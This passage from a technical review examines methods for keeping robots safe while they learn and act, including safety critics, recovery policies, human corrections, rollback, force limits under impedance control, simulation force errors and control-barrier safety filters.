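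In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) mainly criticize SafeVLA for applying its penalty everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger, which can make the robot too cautious. Their method trains the policy only on the task reward while the robot can still stay safe. Once a violation looks unavoidable or nearly so, the policy learns only to get back to safety.

The switch depends on a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. A state's safety value is the lowest margin the robot will pass through if it behaves as safely as possible from then on. Leaving out the discount factor, this is

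V(s) = max over policies π of ( min over times t of ℓ(s_t) )

An arm swinging towards a glass too fast to stop in time has a negative value before it touches anything, while the sum of costs up to that point is still zero.

A network learns to estimate this value from experience. The margin comes from a second vision-language model, which scores each camera image on separate questions. For driving, the five questions are how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether the robot is touching it, how much of it is hidden from view, and how much room is left. The researchers weight and add the scores, then calibrate them against one label per attempt, which records whether anything unsafe happened. People therefore don't have to label every step, but the margin doesn't reflect hazards that the images don't show, such as excessive grip force.

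Tayal and Nambi report that their method showed 57% less measured unsafe behavior than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, averaged over five environments. Three of these involve only driving, one is SafeVLA's fetching task, and in the last a Franka arm reaches for a position on a table, so none involves working with a tool. Tayal and Nambi are from a different group than SafeVLA's, but they have a competing method to promote.

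Their value takes a minimum over time, but where the outcome depends on chance, the formula for training the network still takes an average. Suppose the present margin is 1, and the next one will be 1 with a probability of 99.9% and −100 otherwise. The average is about 0.9, which is positive, so this method would treat the state as safe and, like the budget, allow the rare disaster.

*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses another weakness, the harm a robot does while learning. It trains a VLA inside a learned model that generates video of what an action would lead to and predicts the action's safety cost. The policy can then practise on predicted accidents, if the model predicts them correctly.

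### From the simulator's average to a real robot

SafeVLA's robustness tests show how easily a policy can exceed its cost limit when its surroundings look different. The researchers changed the lighting, the colours of walls and floors, or the materials of objects, and then all three at once. The cost of finding objects rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of 2.3 in every case. Success fell by only 2.6 to 6.1 points, so a developer watching the success rate might not notice the change. The costs stayed far below FLaRe's, which suggests that cautious behaviour carries over to new conditions better than adherence to a specific limit does. When the researchers set goals that the robot could not reach, SafeVLA's cost was 2.2 per attempt, while FLaRe kept colliding with things and reached 71.7.

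Zhang and colleagues ran a picking task on a physical robot with two arms and robotic hands. They report that the robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They published videos, but no number of trials, success rate or measure of harm. Software first converted the camera images into object poses, so the demonstration gives little evidence of whether the VLA would recognize a hazard in real images. The researchers say extensive physical testing is a necessary next step.

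Nothing in the trained policy enforces the budget once the robot is running, either, because the multiplier is used only during training. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA and proposes adding a safety filter.

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence of safety. SafeVLA's result is empirical evidence that the policy commits fewer of the listed violations, on average, in houses like those in the simulator. This is a good reason to try the policy on a real robot before one trained on task reward alone, but not enough reason to trust it near fragile objects, because a harm that occurs in 0.1% of attempts has an 82% chance of never appearing in a test of 200. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would need about 3,000 consecutive attempts without that harm. At one minute each, these would take 50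 hours, and the laboratory would have to repeat them after any change to the policy.

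## Learning on the physical robot without breaking things

When a robot practises with real objects, its mistakes do damage during training, even if the finished policy is careful. An untrained policy moves almost at random, and even a good one has to try variations to improve. A cost budget like SafeVLA's does not prevent these early accidents, because the algorithm raises the penalty only after violations happen.

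Accidents also interrupt practice. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) requires a robot in a long training run to avoid damaging itself and to leave the scene in a state where it can try again.

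In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an attempt ended with no reward if the robot's end effector left an allowed range of positions and rotations. The researchers measured the range in human demonstrations and enlarged it by a fixed amount. In one task they also blocked the space under a metal hook, because the arm hit the hook there. A boundary like this protects the surroundings, but a robot that stays inside it can still crush or drop what it is holding.

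### How practice wears out a robot

Researchers usually mention wear without measuring it. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024) is an exception. It describes a rig of motorized soft-robot modules that learned by RL on the hardware itself. The rig completed runs of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 steps. The next run should have lasted about 131,000 steps, but the hardware failed after 10,714. By then the system had been active for 7.25 days.

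Robot hands are especially delicate. Huang and colleagues chose the Shadow hand for their experiments on gentle touch partly because opposing tendons move its joints, which makes it more prone to wear. In *DeXtreme* (2022), an Allegro hand turned a cube in its fingers. The ribbon cables between the finger joints could break or burn, which disabled the joints, and the researchers began fixing the hand themselves because repairs were slow. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the fingers of a LEAP hand gradually worked loose, so the researchers printed a reinforced base with extra screws. They also limited the hand's speed and the range of several joints.

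The policies for the Allegro and LEAP hands had learned in simulation, so this wear came from running and testing them. Learning on the hand itself adds many more hours of movement. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) cites a project that trained a hand for over 60 hours without human resets, using tasks that set up the scene for one another. This saves human effort but does not reduce wear. The paper says that no earlier work considers robot time, wear and human attention together when choosing what a robot should practise next.

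### Learning to predict a failure

A *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, describe one that needs only a yes-or-no label for each state. The label I(s) is 1 if something has gone wrong, such as a dropped object, and 0 otherwise. Given the current state s and a proposed action a, the critic estimates

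Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor for risk. If an action is certain to cause a failure k steps later, Q is γᵏ. The robot rejects any action whose Q is above a threshold ε and draws another from the policy.

The critic's estimates depend on the behaviour in its training data. If the data include the wild movements from the start of training, the critic may rate even a careful action as dangerous, because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from a policy whose actions it is already filtering.

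A critic also needs examples of failure. *Leave no Trace* (2017) acknowledges that a robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by splitting training into two phases. In the first, the robot fails where failure does little damage, such as in simulation, at low speed or under supervision. In the second, it learns a new task while the critic filters its actions.

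The method was tested only in simulation, on navigation, four-legged walking and turning an object in a five-fingered hand, and reportedly led to substantially fewer falls and drops than earlier methods. How well it protects a real robot would depend on how closely the first phase of training resembles the second. For example, a critic trained only on falling wooden blocks would have no data on a glass cracking in the gripper.

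### Handing over to a second policy

Rejecting actions doesn't help if every available action is risky, for example because the arm is already moving towards an obstacle. Recovery RL adds a second policy for these situations:

1. Before practice begins, people or simple programs make the robot violate the constraints, for example by steering it into obstacles. The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from the recordings.
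2. During practice, the task policy, which learns only from the task reward, proposes an action.
3. If the critic's estimate is within the threshold, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise the recovery policy picks an action that lowers the estimated risk.
4. The critic and both policies then learn from the result. The task policy's training data list the action it proposed, even if the recovery policy replaced it, so that it learns what its risky proposals lead to. In simulation, the robot rarely completed its task without this relabelling.

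Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. The policy had to use small overhead camera images to guide the end effector to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They set γ to 0.55 and the threshold to 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, which is just enough to trigger a handover. A collision that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.028, so the task policy stays in control.

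The paper "Recovery RL" compares three methods, each trained three times on the robot, by (successes + 1)/(violations + 1). Its own method, also called Recovery RL, scored about three times as high as the next best, which used a Lagrangian penalty. However, the ratio is a poor measure of the amount of harm, since 90 successes with 30 collisions score slightly higher than 30 successes with 10.

The critic's training data for this test contained 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which involved a collision. That many collisions is acceptable with printed plastic obstacles, but not with wineglasses. Some tasks may need fewer examples. In a simulation where the robot had to pull out one block without toppling the others, the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. At the full set's rate, 1,000 steps would include about 18 violations.

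The researchers also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when a violation happened. In the simulated block task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. On the surgical robot, it was never in control during a violation, because the critic had failed to detect every collision that occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor when recovery is difficult, but this works only if the critic detects the danger.

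### A person who takes over

A person can recognize dangers that are missing from a critic's data. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches the robot practise and can take over with a 3D mouse. The operator uses no numerical threshold and steps in when the robot is stuck or heading for a state from which it can't recover.

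The policy receives camera images and readings from the robot itself, which can include forces. Before practice starts, an operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot earns a reward only when a classifier trained on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples detects that the task is complete.

The system keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's practice in another. It adds human corrections to both stores but the policy's own actions only to the practice store. Half of each training batch comes from each store, so if the demonstration store held 2,000 steps and the practice store 50,000, a step in the demonstration store would be 25 times as likely to be drawn as one in the practice store. A few corrections can therefore have a large effect, but the policy still learns from reward and can improve on what the operator did.

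HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks, which included inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took six. Imitation policies averaged 49.7%, in most tasks with the same amount of human demonstration and correction. The researchers also tried three of the tasks with less human help:

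| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections were decisive in the two assembly tasks, where the robot has to keep adjusting to contact. There is much less evidence about whether they prevented damage. Luo and colleagues measured success, speed and how often the operator intervened. They say that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and the assembled computer booted. A controller also limited how hard the robot could push, so the operator was not the only safeguard.

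An operator is also too slow to prevent some accidents. In the impact model described earlier, a stiff collision peaks after 14 milliseconds, before an operator could react. When a robot learned to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it, the researchers gave no live corrections because they considered them impractical. The policy learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, and it succeeded every time after 1.25 hours of training. However, a tower that collapses during practice is easy to rebuild.

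If the operator repeatedly takes over and finishes the task, the algorithm also credits some of the reward to the moves that led up to the rescue, even if they were dangerous. Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections instead of long interventions that end in success, because the long ones make the algorithm overestimate how good those situations are and can destabilize training.

### Real-world RL for large policies

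These earlier systems trained a separate, fairly small policy for each task. By 2026, much of the work on physical robots started from a VLA that could already do part of the task, and operators still supervised the robots as they practiced. *BEE* (2026) describes free exploration as far too costly on real robots and human corrections as indispensable.

Amin and colleagues mark actions that turned out better than predicted when training their vision-language-action model, π\*0.6. Developers can amplify the mark's effect when the robot runs, but Amin and colleagues warn that amplifying it too much pushes the policy towards extreme, aggressive actions. They instead adjust how good an action must be to get the mark.

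*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, uses a version of this method as a baseline, marking the top-rated 30% of moments as positive. Because this standard is relative, it will mark some moments as positive even if every attempt in the data was rough.

*BEE* uses human corrections to limit how far RL can change the VLA's actions. A network predicts how a person would correct each proposed action and how much such corrections vary in each direction. The limit is tighter in directions where the corrections vary less. If corrections typically vary by 1 mm sideways and 4 mm vertically, weighting by the inverse of the variance makes a sideways deviation count 16 times as much as an equal vertical one. *BEE* reports an average success rate of 91.2% across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other RL methods given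 the same amount of practice. It also needed the fewest interventions on every real task.

Corrections can be poor, particularly on robots that are hard to steer. *ROVE* (2026) reports that operators of humanoid robots often give hesitant or mistaken corrections, and that a policy trained on these corrections as expert examples can learn the same faults. The paper's method instead learns to estimate which parts of the mixed data show progress.

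Fewer attempts and closer supervision should reduce damage, but researchers rarely test this directly. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, measures success without help, human intervention and efficiency when training on five real tasks, but does not measure damage separately. *SafeDojo* measures safe success and moves the risky practice into a learned video model. It reports the highest average rate of safe success among the methods it compared on five tasks with a Franka arm. However, its safety network predicts the probability of contact, which does not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

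### Checking actions and backing up

A robot can also retreat when it predicts trouble. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a mobile robot watched one video of a person doing a household task, then adapted the movements to its own body by trial and error. The robot did not train its task policy by RL, but it checked each action with safety critics.

There is one critic for each kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The critics take a 3D scan of the scene, the robot's joint readings and a proposed action. They learned from failures in simulation, without breaking anything. As the formula is written, they predict only whether the next state will be unsafe, so they may miss a problem that builds up over several steps.

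At each step, the robot samples actions close to the person's movement and carries out those with the lowest risk. If the risk of every sample is above the threshold, the robot reverses its last action and tries again. If about 50 such actions bring no progress, it returns to the point where it grasped the object and tries a different grip.

The researchers tested the robot on seven tasks, five times each, while a person marked unsafe actions. With the critics, 0.6% of actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% during exploration without them. The robot using the critics completed between 40% and 100% of attempts, depending on the task. At a rate of 0.6%, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 50 is about 26%, if the actions are independent. The critics also blocked some movements that would have worked.

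*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a finished VLA without changing it. One network uses recent images, joint readings and the proposed action to predict the probability of a hazard and how soon it will occur. It makes separate predictions for hazards to the robot, such as a collision or a stuck arm, and hazards to objects, such as a drop. Another network chooses about once a second whether to continue, save the current arm pose as a safe point, or return to an earlier safe point. After a return, the VLA runs again and may take a different path because its actions are partly random.

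The VLAs learned by imitation. Lou and colleagues trained only the network that decides when to return by RL, in simulation. They ran 384 simulated attempts per method, with these results for the VLA π0:

| Method | Success | Attempts with a robot hazard | Attempts with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action, without moving back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
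| SAFE, a failure detector, with backtracking | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Choosing a new action without moving back prevented over half of the object hazards but few of the robot hazards, because a wedged arm usually has to back out. The differences between SafeLoop and SAFE are small enough to be due to chance.

Lou and colleagues trained the hazard predictor further on labelled images from a physical robot, then ran 25 attempts on the robot at each of three tasks: folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate stayed about the same. Lou and colleagues say new kinds of hazard need new labelled examples.

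### Which damage a robot can undo

Reversing the arm's movement restores the robot's pose but not always the scene. If the gripper has pulled a drawer open and still holds the handle, reversing the movement closes the drawer. But a cup that the arm has pushed aside stays where it is, because the arm isn't gripping it and can't pull it back.

| What happened | Does moving the arm back undo it? | Can the robot put it right another way? |
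|---|---|---|
| The arm is wedged against a shelf | Usually | Not needed |
| The robot has pulled a drawer open | Yes, if it still holds the handle | Yes, by pushing it shut |
| An empty cup has fallen over unbroken | No | Yes, by standing it up |
| Water has soaked a laptop | No | No |
| A glass has broken | No | No |
| A finger joint has worn loose | No, and the extra movement adds wear | No |

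Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot recover from dropping an object, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that rollback cannot undo irreversible changes.

The robot has to retreat before it loses its grip on a fragile object. A glass that slips off a 75 cm table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, but SafeLoop makes a decision only about once a second. In that time, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s can travel half a metre. Lou and colleagues found that SAFE's risk estimate often rose only after an object had been dropped, which is too late if the object breaks.

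In *Leave no Trace*, the robot learns a second policy alongside the task policy that returns the scene to its starting state. It abandons an attempt when a return starts to look unlikely. In simulation, this reduced the number of resets a person would have to do.

The method treats all such resets as equally bad, although breaking a wineglass costs more than pushing a block out of reach.

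## Limiting force once the robot is touching something

Backing away helps when contact is a mistake. A robot pushing a plug into a socket has to stay in contact, but it can crack the socket by pushing too hard. The force depends on the policy's targets and the controller that turns them into motor torques.

### An arm that behaves like a spring

With *impedance control*, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected its end effector to the target:

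F = K(x_d − x) + D(ẋ_d − ẋ)

Here x_d is the target position, x is the actual position, and ẋ_d and ẋ are their speeds. The stiffness K sets how strongly the arm pulls towards the target. The damping D resists differences in speed, which keeps the arm from oscillating. Once the arm and the target are both still, only the spring term remains.

The spring term causes the push on a hard table top described earlier. If the target is 10 mm beneath a rigid surface, the arm pushes with a steady 10 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and with 30 newtons at 3,000 newtons per metre.

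A soft arm presses more gently on a surface, but it is also more easily pushed off course. A sideways force of 5 newtons moves the softer arm 5 mm and the stiffer one 1.7 mm. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a robot insert an 8 mm peg into a socket only 0.5 mm wider, so the softer arm would be much more likely to miss. But if the robot has misjudged where the socket is, the stiffer arm presses on the rim three times as hard as the softer one.

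Software can cap the spring's force by keeping the target close to the end effector. If the target is never more than 16 mm away and the stiffness is 400 newtons per metre, the spring cannot push harder than 6.4 newtons. At 25 mm and 800 newtons per metre, the cap is 20 newtons. Noseworthy and colleagues trained with caps between these two values. Such a cap holds whatever the policy outputs, but a low one also prevents tasks that need more force. One of their tasks, closing a snap-fit buckle, took 15 newtons.

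### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

In *variable impedance* learning, the policy outputs a stiffness along with each movement, so the arm can be soft while it locates things by touch and stiff when it has to push. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of actions that an RL policy could output for following a path, opening a door and wiping a surface. It recommended variable impedance, reporting that these policies needed less training and used little energy.

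*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a robot that had to find its way through a maze by touch alone, as a robot might when laying cable inside a wall. A Franka arm moved a peg 30 mm wide along a channel 50 mm wide, with loose obstacles in the way. At each step, the policy chose how far to move in each of two directions, up to 3 cm, and how stiff the arm should be in each, from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks a 3 cm movement straight ahead, the arm pushes steadily against it with 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 at the highest.

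The researchers added a safety critic and a recovery policy, as in Recovery RL. Both received only force and torque readings, so they could not memorise where the walls were. The critic and recovery policy first learned from 40,018 simulated steps, 185 of which broke the force limit. During training, the task policy lost 250 points and the attempt ended if it broke the limit, while it earned 1,000 points for reaching the exit. The paper does not give the limit in newtons.

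In simulation, a robot with its stiffness fixed at 300 newtons per metre exceeded the force limit least often but got stuck at the obstacles. With variable stiffness, it got through and exceeded the limit less often than with stiffness fixed at 1,000. The policy learned to be stiff in the direction of travel and soft sideways, so it could push obstacles along while yielding to the walls. After training, it completed 100 simulated runs without exceeding the limit. On the physical arm, it completed four runs out of five, and six out of six after the researchers retrained it with noise in its sensor readings. These are too few runs to tell whether the noise made the difference.

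SRL-VIC enforces its stiffness range, because the policy cannot set a stiffness above 1,000 newtons per metre. It does not enforce the force limit, relying instead on the penalty and a critic that can be wrong. The critic's settings also leave little time for a warning. With a discount of 0.65, a violation that is certain to happen one step later scores 0.65, but the recovery policy takes over only at a threshold of 0.7. A perfectly accurate critic would therefore trigger it only at the last moment. The learned critic's estimates were rougher, and it did help, because the robot broke the force limit more often without the critic and recovery policy.

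Changing the stiffness can also add energy to the arm. A spring of stiffness K stretched by x stores ½Kx² of energy. At 10 mm, it stores 0.015 joules if K is 300 newtons per metre and 0.05 joules if K is 1,000. If the policy stiffens the arm while it presses on something, the motors supply the difference, and the arm lurches when the part gives way. A policy that keeps changing the stiffness at the wrong moments can make the arm shake. *Stability-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning for Contact-rich Manipulation* (2020) reviewed recent RL methods for contact tasks and found that none guaranteed stability, either during learning or afterwards.

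One remedy is an *energy tank*, a running count of how much energy the controller may still put into the arm. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), a thesis by the lead researcher on SRL-VIC, also limits energy. The policy learns to avoid adding energy, and the controller enforces the limit when the robot runs. Even with energy limited, the peak force still depends on how stiff the contact is. An impact that puts 0.05 joules into a contact of stiffness k produces a peak force of √(2 × 0.05 × k) newtons, which is 10 newtons on a pad with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and about 71 newtons on a surface with a stiffness of 50,000.

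### Giving the policy a force limit

FORGE gives the policy the allowed force as an input, F_th, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for any excess:

penalty = β · max(0, |F| − F_th)

In the peg task, β is 0.2, so a step at 5 newtons over the limit reduces the reward by 1 point. The researchers varied the limit between 5 and 10 newtons during training, so a developer can change it later without retraining. They also varied the stiffness at random. The policy did not set the stiffness or receive it as an input, so it had to infer from the measured force how hard its movements were pressing.

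They trained in simulation and tested on a Franka arm, with errors of up to 5 mm in the robot's estimate of where the socket, gear or bolt was. The table below compares the results with those of IndustReal, an earlier method whose policy receives no force readings. Each row covers 45 trials.

| Task | Method | Success | Average force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | FORGE | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
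| Insert a peg | IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |
| Mesh a gear | FORGE | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Mesh a gear | IndustReal | 87% | 9.8 N | 20.5 N |
| Thread a nut | FORGE | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N |
| Thread a nut | IndustReal | 36% | 12.6 N | 22.3 N |

FORGE was gentler in every task and clearly more successful with the nut, which slips easily in the gripper. But in every task its average peak force was above 10 newtons, the highest limit used in its training. So FORGE encourages the robot to stay under the force limit but enforces only the looser cap on the spring. In a separate test with the limit at 7.5 newtons, FORGE's average force stayed low at five stiffness settings, while IndustReal's rose with the stiffness.

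For the buckle, the robot started with a limit of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 newtons after each attempt that the policy classified as a failure. It closed the buckle in all ten runs. Nine runs took three attempts, by which point the limit was 17.5 newtons. In the other, the buckle closed at a limit of 12.5 newtons, so the robot probably pressed harder than its limit allowed. If a part is stuck because it is crooked, raising the limit automatically may also break it.

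*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, September 2026) combines a force limit with variable stiffness. The policy receives the force limit and requests a controller gain, which determines how stiff the arm is. The developer sets a permitted range of gains, and software moves any request outside that range to the nearest permitted value. Only the gain range is enforced this way; the policy is encouraged to stay within the force limit by penalties that begin before the force reaches it.

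The study ran only in simulation. A Franka arm pushed a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by 17 degrees, with limits between 6.5 and 9 newtons on the force along the hole. An attempt counted as a success only if the peg went in and the force never exceeded the limit. The policy succeeded in 85.8% of attempts, averaged over five training runs. A controller without a learned policy, which kept the gain at the middle of the permitted range, succeeded in 50.1%.

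Variable stiffness explains only part of this difference. In the hardest conditions, with low limits and high friction, the policy succeeded in 72% of attempts and the fixed controller in 19%. Fixing only the policy's gain at the middle of the range reduced this 53-point gap by about 14 points. When the researchers replaced every gain request with the same number and had the software fit it to the permitted range, the policy did almost as well as with its own requests. Its clearest response to a lower force limit was to push the peg in more slowly.

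The peg went in on 96.5% of attempts, but about one in nine of those insertions broke the force limit. At 6.5 newtons, the lowest limit in the training range, the policy stayed within the limit in 37% of attempts, compared with 3% for a policy trained without the limit as an input. At 5.5 newtons, below the training range, the policy still inserted most pegs but broke the limit on every insertion, so a developer can't rely on it to stop when the limit is too low for the task.

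*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (October 2026) trains a low-level policy with the same kind of penalty as FORGE. The policy adjusts the joint targets, and an input sets whether it follows a separate task command or yields to contact.

### A stop that does not depend on the policy

A simple way to enforce a force limit is to stop the robot when a reading exceeds it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a UR5e arm pushing a wooden block to a target made an emergency stop if a joint's torque passed a threshold. Its end effector could move at no more than 0.1 m/s.

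The other safeguards in this study are less strict. The reward fell by 0.2 at every step when the force sensor read 50 newtons or more. The penalty was the same at 50 newtons as at 500, so it gave the robot no incentive to make a hard collision gentler. The researchers also added a correction to each action in proportion to the measured force, which makes the arm yield when something pushes back.

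In simulation, policies trained without force or touch sensing sometimes shoved the block hard and let it slide to the target, or rolled it there. Adding force and touch sensing raised the success rate when any collision counted as a failure. The researchers ran only 10 trials of each method on the physical arm, and every method succeeded far less often than in simulation. An emergency stop can prevent a long, crushing push, but it acts only after the torque passes the threshold.

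### Eggs, fruit and tissue

The grip itself can also break a fragile object. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object against a pull of up to 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 60 g egg weighs about 0.6 newtons, so with μ at 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.6 newtons to keep it from slipping. If the robot sets the egg down too firmly and the carton pushes back with 5 newtons, each finger needs about 4.4 newtons. Limiting the contact force therefore lets the robot use a gentler grip. FORGE shows the same connection with a nut, which slipped out of the gripper every time under policies trained without the force penalty.

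The robot rarely knows the friction in advance, and a wet egg needs a firmer grip than a dry one. According to Zhang, touch sensors in the fingertips measure pressure distribution and detect the first signs of slipping. With these readings, a controller can start with a light grip and tighten it only when the object begins to slip.

Experiments often use touch more crudely. Lin and colleagues recorded only whether each fingertip reading exceeded 0.1 newtons, because such sensors are hard to calibrate. This shows whether the fingers are touching an egg, but not whether they are about to crush it. Zhang's thesis also describes TacVLA, a vision-language-action model that receives touch readings through a gate that depends on contact, and reports that it made fine manipulation more robust. Limiting grip force is a different goal that requires a calibrated force reading and a force limit for the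 object.

Soft objects also change the arithmetic of impedance control, because they give way along with the arm. If the object has stiffness k and the target lies a distance d below its surface, the steady force is

F = d · Kk / (K + k)

Suppose a piece of soft tissue has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and the target is again 10 mm deep. An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 presses with 3.3 newtons and dents the tissue by 6.7 mm. An arm with a stiffness of 3,000 presses with 4.3 newtons and dents it by 8.6 mm. Tripling the arm's stiffness triples the force on a rigid surface but raises it by only 29% on this tissue. A limit of 5 newtons would permit both dents, so tissue and ripe fruit may need a limit on depth as well.

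In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues also recommend limiting both the *impulse* (force multiplied by time) and how fast the force rises, with separate limits for fragile areas.

### Why forces in simulation mislead

All the policies in these experiments learned to limit force in a simulator, where the force depends on numbers that somebody chose. He and Deng changed some of those numbers after training:

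| Change | Inserted within the force limit |
|---|---|
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8% |
| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% |
| Friction above the training range (1.25 instead of at most 1.10) | 14.9% |
| Several demanding changes at once, including sensor noise | 0% |

A real workpiece could easily be 25% stiffer than its simulated version. If the simulated contact is too soft, the policy exceeds the force limit on the real part, whereas simulated contact that is too stiff makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

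The controller can also differ between simulation and the physical robot. IndustReal trained its policies with low gains that kept the simulated force below 3 newtons, then used much higher gains on the physical robot, which allowed 15 newtons or more. Friction in the joints has the opposite effect, reducing the commanded force before it reaches the gripper. Noseworthy and colleagues simulated this friction with a *dead zone*, which cancelled the first 0 to 5 newtons of each command. They chose the amount at random for each attempt, varied the friction of the parts and added noise to the force readings.

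Random variation cannot correct for a collision that is over before the policy can react. FORGE's policy sends a new target every 67 milliseconds, but the stiff impact described earlier, with a 4 kg arm, peaks after 14 milliseconds. At 0.1 m/s, the peak is about 45 newtons. If the sensor reading arrives 5 milliseconds late, the force reaches 24 newtons before any software can respond.

Making the arm softer limits the push that follows an impact but hardly changes the impact itself, even with a controller as fast as FORGE's, which runs 1,000 times a second. The arm moves less than a millimetre between first contact and the peak force, and over that distance a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre changes its force by only 0.9 newtons.

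A simulator may miss the peak force of a collision. For example, He and Deng's simulator computes forces 120 times a second, or once every 8.3 milliseconds. Suppose a half-kilogram part moving at 0.1 m/s hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. The force peaks at about 16 newtons after 5 milliseconds. A simulator that treats both bodies as rigid and stops the part within one step would average the force over that step and report 6 newtons. The robot would then appear to stay under a 9-newton limit in simulation but exceed it in the real collision. To keep the real peak below 9 newtons, the part has to arrive at less than 0.06 m/s, and the 4 kg arm at less than 0.02 m/s.

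## Checking each movement before it is made

A force limit helps only once the robot is touching something, but a stiff impact peaks before software can respond, and the robot should not touch most objects in a room at all. A *safety filter* checks each movement before the motors carry it out. It takes the policy's proposed action and a description of the scene, and outputs an action that keeps the robot within its constraints. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes the filter as a separate module, the last one before the machine. Developers can therefore add one to a finished policy, whether it was learned by RL or by imitation. Any guarantee depends on the scene description being correct.

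### A speed limit that tightens with distance

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. To keep a robot's hand away from a glass, a developer can choose

h = distance − minimum distance

The filter then permits only movements for which

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up the room it has left.

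Suppose the hand is 0.10 m from the glass, the minimum distance is 0.02 m and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.08 m and ḣ must be at least −0.16 m/s, so the hand may approach at no more than 0.16 m/s. At a distance of 0.04 m, the limit falls to 0.04 m/s. A hand that always moved at the limit would cover 63% of the remaining distance to the minimum every half second and never reach it. The rule doesn't restrict movement around the glass or away from it. If the hand is 1 cm too close, h is −0.01 m and the hand must move away at 0.02 m/s or faster.

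An obstacle's movement towards the hand counts towards the limit on how fast the gap may close. If h is 0.02 m, the gap may close at 0.04 m/s at most. If the glass is sliding towards the hand at 0.05 m/s, the hand must back away at 0.01 m/s or faster.

Real filters check the rule at intervals, which limits how large α can safely be. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) used an α of 10 with 20 commands a second. Each command lasts 50 milliseconds, so the arm may use up half of its remaining room before the next check. At this rate, with an α above 20, a single permitted command could carry the arm past the minimum distance.

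### Whether the robot can brake in time

The rule also assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the limit falls. In the example, the hand would have to brake at α²h, or 0.32 m/s², which is easy. With an α of 20, the rule would permit 1.6 m/s at the same distance and require braking at 32 m/s². An arm that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 5), or about 26 cm, to stop from that speed, which is more than the 8 cm available.

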